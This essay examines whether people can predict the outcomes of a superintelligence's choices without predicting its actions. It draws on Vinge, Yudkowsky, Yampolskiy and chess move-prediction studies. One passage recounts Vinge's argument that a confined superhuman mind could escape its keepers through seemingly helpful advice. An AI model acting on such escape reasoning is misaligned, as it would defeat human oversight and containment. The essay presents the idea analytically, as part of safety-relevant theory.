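# Predicting outcomes without predicting actions: can we forecast the results of a superintelligence's choices?

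## The question and the words it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Novelists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether people could predict anything about the outcomes such an agent would cause. Some hold that a lesser mind can know nothing about what a greater one will do. Others reply that people can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Their usual example is a chess beginner playing a world champion, who can predict that the champion will win without being able to predict the champion's next move.

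A person can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves, even though the moves alone produce the final position. Explaining why, and how far this holds beyond chess, requires defining a few terms.

An agent is anything that chooses what to do for the sake of a goal, and an action is a single choice it makes on the way to that goal. In a game, an action is a move, such as the champion, playing White, retreating a bishop on move fourteen. An outcome class is a set of end states that share one feature. All the final positions in which White has won form one outcome class, which is enormous because it includes the results of both quick checkmates and endings that last eighty moves. An outcome forecast names an outcome class and leaves open the actions that lead to it. "The champion will win" is an outcome forecast, while "The champion will retreat the bishop" is a forecast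 of an action.

Outcome classes vary in size, and how useful a forecast is depends on the size of its class. "The game will end" is safe but useless. "The champion will win" rules out draws and losses, and the beginner could sensibly bet on it. "The champion will win by checkmate with a rook before move thirty" is still an outcome forecast, but making it requires knowledge of the champion's play that the beginner lacks. Anyone who claims to foresee the results of a superintelligence's choices therefore has to say which class they mean and how wide it is.

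The beginner can predict the result of a game against a champion because the beginner knows that the champion is far stronger and is trying to win. The small number of possible results isn't enough to explain this success. White has twenty legal first moves and a game of chess has only three possible results, so the result is easier to guess, but a random guess among the three would be right only one time in three. If two equally weak beginners played, the same three results would be possible, but an onlooker would have no good reason to back either player.

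Writers define superintelligence in slightly different ways. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes it as intelligence "of far greater than human levels". The range of its abilities matters as much as their level. A champion outplays a beginner at one activity, under rules they both know, while a superintelligence would outdo everyone at nearly everything, including activities that have no written rules. As of October 2026, there is no general agreement that any existing system meets that description.

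### The story Vinge could not write

The doubt about predicting such agents comes in large part from a rejected story. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, published "Bookworm, Run!" in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. He had in mind a sequel about the first amplified human, a person with intelligence raised above the normal range by technology, but he never wrote it. He did once try a similar story, and the editor John Campbell returned it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

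Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, quotes the passage in which Vinge tells this story and draws a lesson from it. He tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself falling into an abyss. He thought writers meet the same problem whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own. He predicted that when such intelligences arrive, history will reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and people will no longer be able to understand the world.

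Campbell's verdict applies most directly to actions. A novelist has to write what the amplified human says and does, scene by scene, with only an ordinary mind to think it up. Anyone could have written a one-line synopsis in which the heroine outwits everybody who tries to stop her. Vinge drew a much broader conclusion, going from the scenes he could not write to a world that nobody could understand. But he also wrote that new models must be applied after the break, so perhaps some model would work there.

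Vinge made the claim in print in January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry lists that article as the earliest known use of the word in this sense. He compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He advised that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. Looking back in 2001, he said the world after the transition is opaque because the creative impetus no longer comes from us once something smarter than humans exists, a reason that has little to do with cleverness as such.

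The fullest version is Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The new minds would then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds on a still shorter timescale. He drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine able to surpass every human intellectual activity could also design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science fiction writers had been the first to feel it, as an "opaque wall across the future".

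He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a different and better kind of mind, which extra speed alone would not produce. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

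Yet the essay makes the kind of outcome forecast that an opaque wall should prevent. Vinge was arguing that people could not safely keep a superhuman machine locked up and use only its results. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, he argued, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Vinge predicted a class of outcomes, those in which the prisoner gets out, without specifying what the advice would be. He chose an easy case, because the prisoner is only weakly superhuman, a person who thinks faster, and everyone knows what a prisoner wants.

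### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the claim for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. He wrote that in earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. This group mostly attacked the idea that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson argued that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition.

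Vinge now defended a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. In *Singularity*, a post to the email discussion that followed, Hanson (1998) concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason he still liked the word.

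Every outcome forecast is worthless if the future is unknowable, but if it is only less understandable, some forecasts may survive, and somebody has to find out which. Vinge tried one. He recalled suggesting, possibly through a character in a story, that after the singularity any goal might be attainable as long as a human could state it and measure success objectively. He then granted that one of the commentators had produced clear goals that no intelligence could attain. The objection weakened his forecast about superhuman minds, just as objections can weaken forecasts about ordinary matters. Vinge called such speculation "a matter of life and death" if the transition is slow.

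In the same email discussion, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) considered the popular analogy that superhuman minds will be to humans as humans are to insects. Hal Finney found grounds for hope in this analogy, which people usually offer as a reason for despair. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it flees from large animals, which is the right response because some people do try to catch butterflies. Fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around humans with equally crude models. Humans might likewise get a few simple things right about minds whose inner life is far beyond their understanding.

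Finney's argument shows that a great gap in intelligence does not rule out all prediction, but it gives much less support to any particular forecast. Insects respond well to large animals because natural selection, over countless encounters, eliminated those that responded badly. Humans have no record of encounters with superintelligences, so they would have to reach their crude model by argument.

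### Yudkowsky's three schools

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different claims. Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change leads to more technological change and so speeds up. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of the Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, is that minds better than human ones will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is "absolutely unpredictable". The Intelligence Explosion school, which follows Good and in which Yudkowsky counted himself,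 holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky complained that people blended the three together. He said their core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the Event Horizon by predicting at all, and the Intelligence Explosion by assuming that progress will keep its old pace.

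This distinction is useful for forecasting because it separates the claim that we cannot know from the claim that we can know some things. The Intelligence Explosion school freely forecasts outcomes. For example, when asked what people with computer-enhanced brains would do with their extra intelligence, Yudkowsky answered that one good bet is designing the next generation of enhancements, but he did not describe the design.

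In Yudkowsky's summary, the argument for the strong Event Horizon claim is that only a mind as smart as a superhuman intelligence could know what that intelligence would do, just as only a player as strong as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could know its next move. The argument concludes that the future after such minds exist is absolutely unpredictable. But its premises are only about actions, and they don't show that the results of those actions are unpredictable too. By the same reasoning, a beginner who can't predict a chess champion's moves would have to call a game between them a toss-up.

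### Three answers

One possible answer is that people can foresee nothing about the results of a superintelligence's choices. Its defenders can start from Vinge's principle, which says that you cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do, because if you could, you would be as capable yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to any domain too complicated for perfect play. The defenders must then show that the results are unpredictable too, and the chess example shows that unpredictable actions do not guarantee this. They can also start from the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can foresee what depends on knowledge not yet gained. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* applies Popper's criticism to talk of the singularity. Popper's argument does not depend on one mind being cleverer than another, so the chess example does not refute it.

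Yudkowsky and others answer instead that people can foresee results even when they cannot foresee actions. Arbital's name for this is Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a capable agent will do but more confident of the result. On this view, anyone dealing with a more capable agent, including a superintelligence, is normally in the beginner's position.

A more guarded answer is that people can foresee results only under conditions that may not hold. Chess meets those conditions so reliably that they are easy to miss. The rules define winning, and a champion in a serious game can be trusted to want to win. Skill decides nearly everything, because there are no dice or hidden cards. The possible results are also known before the first move. If any of these conditions fails, the beginner can no longer be confident of the result. A champion playing a small grandchild may mean to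 lose, and a champion at roulette has no advantage over anyone else. No rules fix what a superintelligence wants or guarantee that its ability will decide the outcome, so anyone who forecasts its results has to argue for each condition separately.

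## Why the moves of a stronger player cannot be predicted

Vinge's principle rests on an argument about copying. Arbital makes it with Deep Blue, and it applies to any human player who has no machine to help:

1. If the player could always name Deep Blue's next move, the player could make that move.
2. A player who always made Deep Blue's moves would play as well as Deep Blue.
3. The player does not play as well as Deep Blue.
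4. Therefore the player cannot always name Deep Blue's next move.

The conclusion follows, but the word "always" makes it weaker than it looks. It would still hold if someone correctly predicted 99 of every 100 moves. If the mistakes fell at random, that person could copy Deep Blue through a whole forty-move game about two times in three (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67). They could still be the weaker player, since a single bad move can lose a game of chess.

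In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave a general version of this argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

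The chess version relies on the observed fact that people lose to Deep Blue, while the proof relies on a definition and so would apply to any superintelligence anyone built. The proof also needs the premise that making the same decisions as a superintelligence means being as smart as one. In chess, anyone who makes the same moves as Deep Blue is playing as well as Deep Blue. The premise is less clear for a superintelligence, because a person who found a list of its decisions could follow the list without understanding any of them.

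Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter system, even knowing its final goals. He allows that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and that people may learn to predict an overall outcome with some confidence. His result therefore allows any accuracy between random guessing and perfect prediction, and only measurement can show how accurate a real predictor is.

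A weaker player who cannot predict a stronger player's moves need not have false beliefs about them. A forecaster who knows nothing about chess can give each of White's twenty possible first moves a 5% chance. Exactly one of the twenty will happen, so 5% of these forecasts come true, whoever is playing. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that things given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, but the forecasts would not help anyone copy a champion's moves.

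### Computing a move and foreseeing it

A commenter on Arbital's page objected that Deep Blue is a program, so a patient person could work through all its calculations on paper and arrive at its exact move.

A person could in principle work out a chess engine's move by doing its calculations by hand, but this would take far too long in practice. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network for Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess engine. The network can choose a move without looking ahead, using about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations. At one operation per second, day and night, a person would need about 240 years to find one move.

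A clerk with unlimited time, though, could follow the program's instructions to work out every move it would make, and could play as well as the program by making those moves. Premise 3 would then be false of the clerk, so the copying argument would not apply. The clerk would not need to know whether a move was good, because all the chess skill would be in the instructions.

The objection confuses computing an action with foreseeing it. Someone computes an action by running the process that produces it, or a copy of that process, and foresees it by working it out from their own understanding of the agent and its situation. Vinge's principle rules out reliable foresight by a weaker mind but not computation, which is why Arbital adds the condition "without machine aid". A fast computer running a second copy of Deep Blue could give the first copy's moves in advance, provided both copies behaved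 the same way. But the forecast would come from a program as strong as Deep Blue, and the person reading it would be no better at chess. Computing a superintelligence's decision this way would likewise require running a superintelligence.

### When a weaker player can name the move

A beginner can sometimes predict a champion's move with certainty. A player in check may have only one legal move, which anyone who knows the rules can find. Other moves are almost forced. If an opponent captures the champion's queen and the champion can safely recapture, the champion will usually do so. Premise 3 compares strength over whole games, so it allows a weaker player to predict many individual moves.

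Premise 3 fails in a small enough game. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no opponent is stronger than a practised human. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that people can fully check a fixed program for this game from its source code. But even someone who knows the best play can't always predict the move. Every opening square leads to a draw if both sides play correctly, so a perfect player could start anywhere, and an equally good onlooker may fail to name the first move. A player who chose moves by rolling dice would also be hard to predict. Failing to predict a move therefore does not prove that the other player is stronger.

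### Predicting human moves

Researchers have measured how well programs predict chess moves, mostly on games from the website Lichess. They usually report a match rate, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move the player made. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average number of legal moves in a position as roughly thirty, so random guessing would match about 3% of the time.

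Modern work on predicting chess moves starts with Maia, a set of nine neural networks that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained to predict human moves in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. Ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% of the points on average. The test used about 500,000 positions from each band, excluding each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than thirty seconds on the clock.

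The best Maia network matched 52.9% of the moves of players rated around 1900. The strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish, two engines built to win, could easily beat these players but matched only 46.0% and 41.1% of their moves. Weakening Stockfish by limiting how far it looked ahead did not improve its predictions, and its deepest setting predicted even weak players better than its shallower ones did. Letting Maia look ahead, as a strong engine does, lowered its match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. All the models predicted better when one move was much stronger than the rest, since that move is often an obvious one such as a recapture.

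Later models have improved on this slowly. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with one, trained it on 169 million games, and reached an average accuracy of 53.25%. They expected no model to get near 100%, because a player who faces the same position twice will not always make the same move. They also reported that the very best players remain difficult to model. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues released in 2026, matched 57.1% of moves on 884,049 positions, compared with 55.9% for the previous best model. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves.

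Much of the recent gain in predicting human moves comes from information about the person rather than the position. *Otter* (2026) reports that a model given only the board matched human moves 47.61% of the time, compared with 55.23% for a model also given the clock and the earlier moves. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that a model with clock data beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points over 1.49 million positions, and by 4.92 points when players were very short of time. Shuffling the clock data erased most of the 4.92-point lead.

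Knowing who is playing seems to help less reliably. According to *Matilda*, tuning Maia to one person can add 4 or 5 points, but it takes at least 5,000 of that person's games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.5% from tuning Maia-2 to individuals.

So the best programs still fail to predict more than two in five of the moves that ordinary people make. Vinge's principle cannot explain this, because the engines are much stronger than the people. Amateurs are hard to predict because they are inconsistent and make odd mistakes, which a program that looks for good moves predicts poorly.

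### Copying a stronger player

The copying argument concerns the opposite case, in which the predictor is weaker than the player. Ruoss and colleagues came close to testing it by training networks of up to 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The networks learned to reproduce these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, a network rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating, without looking ahead. It could not rely on memorized positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

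The largest network earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament against other programs, rated on a separate scale, it scored 2299 and its teacher, Stockfish, scored 2711. The researchers concluded that a network could learn a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish, but a perfect copy was still out of reach. We would expect this from the copying argument, since an imperfect imitator should play worse than the original.

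They also compared three versions of a smaller network, all trained on the same one million games. The first learned to estimate the value of each move, the second to estimate the value of each position, and the third to predict Stockfish's move directly.

| What the network learned | Match with Stockfish's move | Relative rating |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 63.0% | +492 |
| Value of each position | 58.5% | +257 |
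| Stockfish's move | 56.7% | 0 |

Match rate and strength rise together here, but very unevenly. Accuracy rises by 1.8 points and rating by 257 points from the bottom row to the middle one, then accuracy rises by 4.5 points but rating by only 235 from the middle row to the top. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the network in the top row had about thirty times as much training data as the others.

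In newer work, Monroe and colleagues trained networks to imitate Leela's play and found the same link between match rate and rating, but at yet another ratio. Changing how a small network represented the board raised its match rate by 1.9 points and its rating by 83. Their largest network reached 2466 without looking ahead, on a scale that fixed the 2024 network's rating at 2299. They noted that match rates cannot get close to 100% even in principle, because Leela's training games involve some randomness and many positions have several best moves. A network could therefore differ from Leela on many moves without playing any worse.

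### Outplaying the players one imitates

A model trained only to predict weak players can play better than they do, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence*. They trained models on the written moves of Lichess games, without telling them the rules, and used only games by players below a chosen rating. They rated each model from 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass the players it learned from, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the data.

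The result depends on how the model turns its predictions into moves. A model that imitates a group exactly will play each move as often as the group does, mistakes included. If $k$ players contribute equally and player $i$ earns an average reward of $R_i$, the exact imitator earns

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_k}{k},$$

which can never exceed the reward of the best player. The models did better because the researchers lowered a setting called temperature until each model nearly always played the move it considered most probable. This works like a majority vote. If each player makes different mistakes, the mistakes are outvoted and the good moves survive.

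The chess master Yosha Iglesias gives an example in *Oracle*, her account of a program she built to predict human moves. In one amateur game, White blundered by moving the queen to a bad square. She thinks most players at that level would also have gone wrong, but in so many different ways that the best move would still have been the most common choice. A program that predicted the most common choice would have been wrong about White's move but played better than White.

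A predictor can therefore be stronger than the player it predicts. This doesn't contradict the copying argument, which is only about a predictor that is always right.

### Whether accuracy and strength rise together

The copying argument applies only to perfect prediction. Someone who predicted all of Deep Blue's moves would play as well as Deep Blue, but we can't infer from this how well someone who predicted 60% of them would play.

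Iglesias tested GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, on fast games between Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, two of the strongest chess players in the world. It predicted 60% of their moves, though it plays at a rating of only about 1800. About 5.5% of its predicted moves were blunders, compared with about 2.5% of the grandmasters' actual moves. When she corrected the predictions with help from the chess engine Stockfish, the share of blunders fell to about 3%, but the match rate rose only to 61.5%, because a match rate counts a harmless alternative and a losing blunder as the same kind of miss. Her test was informal, and she makes no scientific claims for it, but it shows how a much weaker player can predict most of a champion's moves and still lose to the champion.

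A program can also be much stronger at chess without being much better at predicting another program's moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how often different programs chose the same move in the same position. Stockfish at its deepest setting agreed with the strongest version of Leela in 47% of positions, and with the Maia network trained on 1900-rated players in 46%. Leela is far stronger than Maia, but its moves would have predicted Stockfish's only slightly better.

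Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He expects prediction to be hardest in novel domains, which chess cannot test because every legal move is known in advance. Within chess, though, the rule can fail badly. As Leela became stronger, that same Maia network predicted it better, matching its move in 28% of positions for a weak early version, 45% for a middling version, and 63% for the strongest. This is probably because the early versions played little better than randomly, while the strongest often chose a good, natural move that a model trained on human games would also choose.

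## How the outcome can be predicted when the moves cannot

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a chess game between Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, and Mr. G, a strong grandmaster who will never be champion. Yudkowsky, a weak player, could guess either man's next move only by looking for the best move himself, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. Yet he believed that Kasparov was the better player. He asked what this belief could mean if it did not change any move he expected.

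His answer was that the belief is about how the game will end. He expected the final position to be in the class of wins for Kasparov, and the more highly he rated Kasparov, the more probability he would put on that class. Someone who knew nothing about the players might give each of the three results a probability of one third. Someone who thought Kasparov somewhat better might give 50% to a Kasparov win, 40% to a draw and 10% to a loss. It takes a long series of games, not just one, to tell which of these forecasts is better.

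The belief has content because the evidence for Kasparov's strength comes from games he has already played, and the forecast is about a new one. It would be empty if "the better player" just meant whoever wins.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a different way of predicting an agent, which he called the intentional stance. The predictor treats the agent as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. People do this constantly, as when someone sees a neighbour running towards a bus stop as a bus pulls in and expects her to get on.

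In chess, a predictor using the intentional stance looks for the move a rational player would make, but a predictor who plays badly has only their own weak skill to find it with. They make the same guess for Kasparov and Mr. G because they treat both as rational players who know the rules and want to win. Those assumptions favour neither man, so to forecast the result, the predictor also has to know how well each of them chooses moves. They can learn this from past results even if they can't tell a good move from a bad one.

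### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky also gives an example without an opponent, in which a local friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city to the airport. The visitor can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but is confident, even before getting into the car, that they will reach the airport. The visitor would make the same forecast if the friend lived in another part of the city, even though the turns would be completely different.

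He contrasted this with two better-known ways of predicting. One is simulation, which starts from a description of the present and works forward step by step. His example is a precise model of the Solar System, which has to include all the major bodies because they pull on one another. A visitor who tried to simulate the drive would need a street map, the starting address and the friend's driving habits, and one mistake at a junction could leave the simulated car in the wrong suburb.

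The other is a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the state at any time directly. Suppose a coin on a table shows heads and is turned over once a minute. It will show heads after any even number of minutes and tails after any odd number, so we can tell that it will show heads after 100 minutes and tails after 37 without tracing each turn. The formula predicts the middle of the process as easily as the end.

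The visitor's reasoning gives the destination without the turns, and doesn't even need the starting point. Instead it depends on three pieces of knowledge about the friend:

1. The friend wants the visitor to catch the flight.
2. The friend is good enough at planning and driving to get there.
3. The friend knows this city well enough to use that skill in it.

The forecast can fail if any of these is false. A friend who secretly wanted the visitor to stay another week might drive anywhere, and skill would only make the detour more convincing. A kind but disorganised friend might set off an hour late. An excellent taxi driver who had arrived from abroad that morning might be as lost as the visitor. The third item concerns how well the friend's skill fits the setting. The visitor can judge this without knowing any street names, because it is enough to know that the friend has lived there for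 twenty years.

The same three items apply to Kasparov: he wants to win, he is highly skilled, and his skill is at chess, the game he is playing.

Knowing these things is enough because the friend chooses each turn to get to the destination. If roadworks close one street, the friend takes another, so the closure would upset any forecast of the turns but not the forecast of the destination. The visitor also has to assume, though, that some route exists and that there is time to take it, since all three items could be true on a day when floods have closed every road to the airport.

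### A random player with the champion's probabilities

Arbital argues that a forecast of the result is more than a lot of weak forecasts of moves added together, using an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. On each of RandomBlue's turns, an onlooker gives a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make in the same position, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. If the onlooker thinks Deep Blue is 30% likely to take a pawn, RandomBlue takes it 30% of the time. The onlooker therefore has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. But an onlooker playing against them would expect to lose to Deep Blue and could reasonably hope to beat RandomBlue.

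Yudkowsky had described the same device in a companion post in 2008, with himself as the onlooker and Kasparov as the champion. He called it Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov and expected it to play much worse than he would himself, because he would choose the move that looked best to him, while the random player would choose that move only some of the time. It would occasionally open by pushing the king's knight's pawn two squares, a poor move that he thought Kasparov would practically never make. Kasparov also makes moves that Yudkowsky considers unlikely, but only when he has a reason that Yudkowsky has missed.

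Yudkowsky never built the random player, but the chess models of Zhang and colleagues support his point, because they played better when they nearly always chose the most probable move. Two players with the same move probabilities can differ in strength because they use those probabilities differently.

The onlooker should also react to a surprising move in opposite ways, depending on which program played it. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so if it plays a move that the onlooker thought was poor, it must have rated that move above the onlooker's favourite. The move is probably better than it looked, and the onlooker should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it probably drew a bad move at random, and the onlooker should expect to win sooner.

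Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the onlooker notices a possible queen sacrifice and thinks there is a 2% chance that it wins the game and a 98% chance that it just loses the queen. The onlooker also believes that Deep Blue would certainly play the sacrifice if it wins, and would play it one time in a thousand if it doesn't. The probability of seeing Deep Blue play it is then

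$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021.$$

If Deep Blue does play it, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the sacrifice wins:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 1}{0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.001} \approx 0.95.$$

RandomBlue also plays the sacrifice about 2.1% of the time, but its choice has nothing to do with whether the sacrifice works. After seeing RandomBlue play it, the onlooker should still think there is a 2% chance that the sacrifice wins. The same move, with the same probability beforehand, raised the onlooker's estimate from 2% to 95% when the other opponent played it. The difference comes entirely from what the onlooker knows about how each opponent chooses.

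### Why the two beliefs can coexist

It is odd to have the same beliefs about every move but different beliefs about the result, because in chess the moves alone settle the result. Suppose the onlooker could give a probability for every move by either side, taking account of all the moves already played. The probability of a whole game with moves $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_T$ would then be

$$P(m_1) \times P(m_2 \mid m_1) \times \dots \times P(m_T \mid m_1, \dots, m_{T-1}),$$

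where each term is the probability of a move given the ones before it. Adding up the probabilities of all the games that end in a win would give the probability of winning. This total would be the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, because every number that goes into it is the same. An onlooker who expects different results from the two players therefore has beliefs that contradict each other.

Nobody could find the contradiction by doing the sum, because with about thirty legal moves in each position, there are roughly $30^{80}$, or $10^{118}$, ways to play forty moves on each side. Arbital concludes that the onlooker can hold both beliefs only because they are not logically omniscient, meaning they don't know every consequence of what they already know. A logically omniscient onlooker who knew the rules of chess would also know which moves win. They would expect Deep Blue to choose good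 moves and would give bad ones much less probability, so their beliefs about the moves would already imply the forecast of the result.

A real onlooker has good reason to trust a direct forecast of the result over the one that the move probabilities imply. Deep Blue's record supports the direct forecast, while small errors in the move probabilities build up over a game. Suppose the onlooker gives a total probability of 2% on each turn to blunders that Deep Blue would never make. Over forty moves, RandomBlue has about a 55% chance of making at least one of them ($1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$). The onlooker's probabilities could therefore be nearly right on every turn and still describe a player who usually makes a losing blunder.

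### A case small enough to calculate

The same pattern appears in a simpler case. An agent has $n$ options, each of which independently works with probability 1/2. The agent can see which options work and picks one of those at random. If none works, it picks any option at random. An observer knows all this but can't see which options work.

To the observer all the options look alike, so the chance of correctly naming the agent's choice is $1/n$. The agent fails only if every option fails, which has probability $(1/2)^n$, so

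$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - 2^{-n}.$$

Adding options makes the agent's choice harder to predict but the result easier to predict. With two options, the observer predicts the choice correctly half the time, and the agent fails a quarter of the time. With twenty, the observer is right only 5% of the time, and the agent fails about once in a million tries.

A blind agent, the counterpart of RandomBlue, would pick an option at random. It would be just as hard to predict, but it would succeed only half the time, however many options it had. If the observer sees the blind agent pick option seven out of twenty, the probability that option seven works stays at 1/2, whereas it rises almost to 1 if the agent with full sight picks it.

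Even a logically omniscient observer could not deduce which options work here, because that is an ordinary fact that only the agent can see. In chess the whole board is visible, so an onlooker can only be ignorant of what follows from the position.

An agent's ability can also fall between checking none of its options and checking all of them. Suppose there are twenty options and the agent has time to check only $k$ of them, chosen at random, where $k$ is less than twenty. It takes a working option if it finds one, and otherwise picks one it hasn't checked. It fails only if all $k$ checked options and its final guess fail, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-(k+1)}$.

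| Options checked, out of twenty | Chance that the observer names the choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 75% |
| 3 | 5% | 93.75% |
| 6 | 5% | 99.2% |
| 19 | 5% | 99.9999% |

An observer comparing an agent that checks one option with an agent that checks six is in the same position as Yudkowsky comparing Kasparov with Mr. G. The observer would guess the same choice for both agents, with the same small chance of being right, but should expect the second to succeed more often. Extra ability also raises the success rate by less and less. Checking one option instead of none adds 25 percentage points, while checking nineteen instead of six adds less than one.

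The calculation depends on knowing what the agent wants. If the agent preferred options that fail, it would pick a working one only when all of them worked, and the chance of success would drop to $2^{-n}$. With twenty options, an observer who mistakenly thought the agent preferred working options would be almost certain of success when failure was almost certain.

### When nothing can work

The case so far assumes that a solution is likely to exist. Now suppose that with probability $q$ nothing can work, as on the day of the flood, and that otherwise the options behave as before. The chance of success becomes

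$$(1 - q)(1 - 2^{-n}),$$

which can never exceed $1 - q$. If $q$ is 10%, an agent with full sight of twenty options succeeds just under 90% of the time, and giving it a thousand options would barely change that. Once the agent is very able, nearly all the uncertainty about the result comes from $q$. Knowing more about the agent's ability doesn't help the observer to estimate $q$, which depends on the problem.

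The formula also assumes that the options fail independently. Suppose instead that all twenty are versions of one plan, like routes to an airport that all cross the same bridge, so either all of them work or none does. Each still works with probability 1/2, and the observer still has a 5% chance of naming the choice, but the agent now succeeds only half the time. If the twenty options form two independent groups of ten, and the options in each group work or fail together, the agent succeeds three quarters of the time, as it would with two independent options.

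Dependence can also help the agent. If exactly one of two options works, and the observer can't tell which, the agent always succeeds. In general,

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - P(\text{every option fails}),$$

and knowing how often each option works is not enough to calculate this. With each option working half the time, the answer can lie anywhere from 1/2 to 1. A forecaster who argues that a very capable agent will succeed because it has so many options also needs to show that they would not all fail for the same reason.

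### Coins, pinball machines and drivers

Some readers of Yudkowsky's posts replied that an outcome can be predictable when the steps leading to it are not, even if no intelligence is involved. About half of many coin flips will be heads, though nobody can predict a single flip. A pinball will eventually drop into the hole at the bottom, whatever path it takes off the bumpers.

The examples are sound, and they show that an outcome can be predictable without anyone aiming at it. But the reasons differ, and with coins the reason is averaging. Someone who flips a fair coin 1,000 times will get between 450 and 550 heads more than 99.8% of the time, because runs of heads and runs of tails tend to cancel out, even though no single flip makes up for earlier ones. The pressure of a gas is steady for much the same reason, since it comes from the impacts of an enormous number of molecules.

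We can predict where a pinball will end up because the table slopes and its walls lead almost every path to the same hole, although a ball can occasionally get stuck. In a simplified machine made of tubes and forks, someone who knew the chance of the ball going left or right at each fork could calculate where it would end up. Forecasting the result of a series of coin flips also requires only the probabilities of each flip.

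We can predict the outcome with Kasparov or the driver because each picks actions that lead to a particular kind of result. The RandomBlue example shows that an onlooker's probabilities for the individual steps are a poor guide to the outcome, because the onlooker also needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve and how well it can achieve it.

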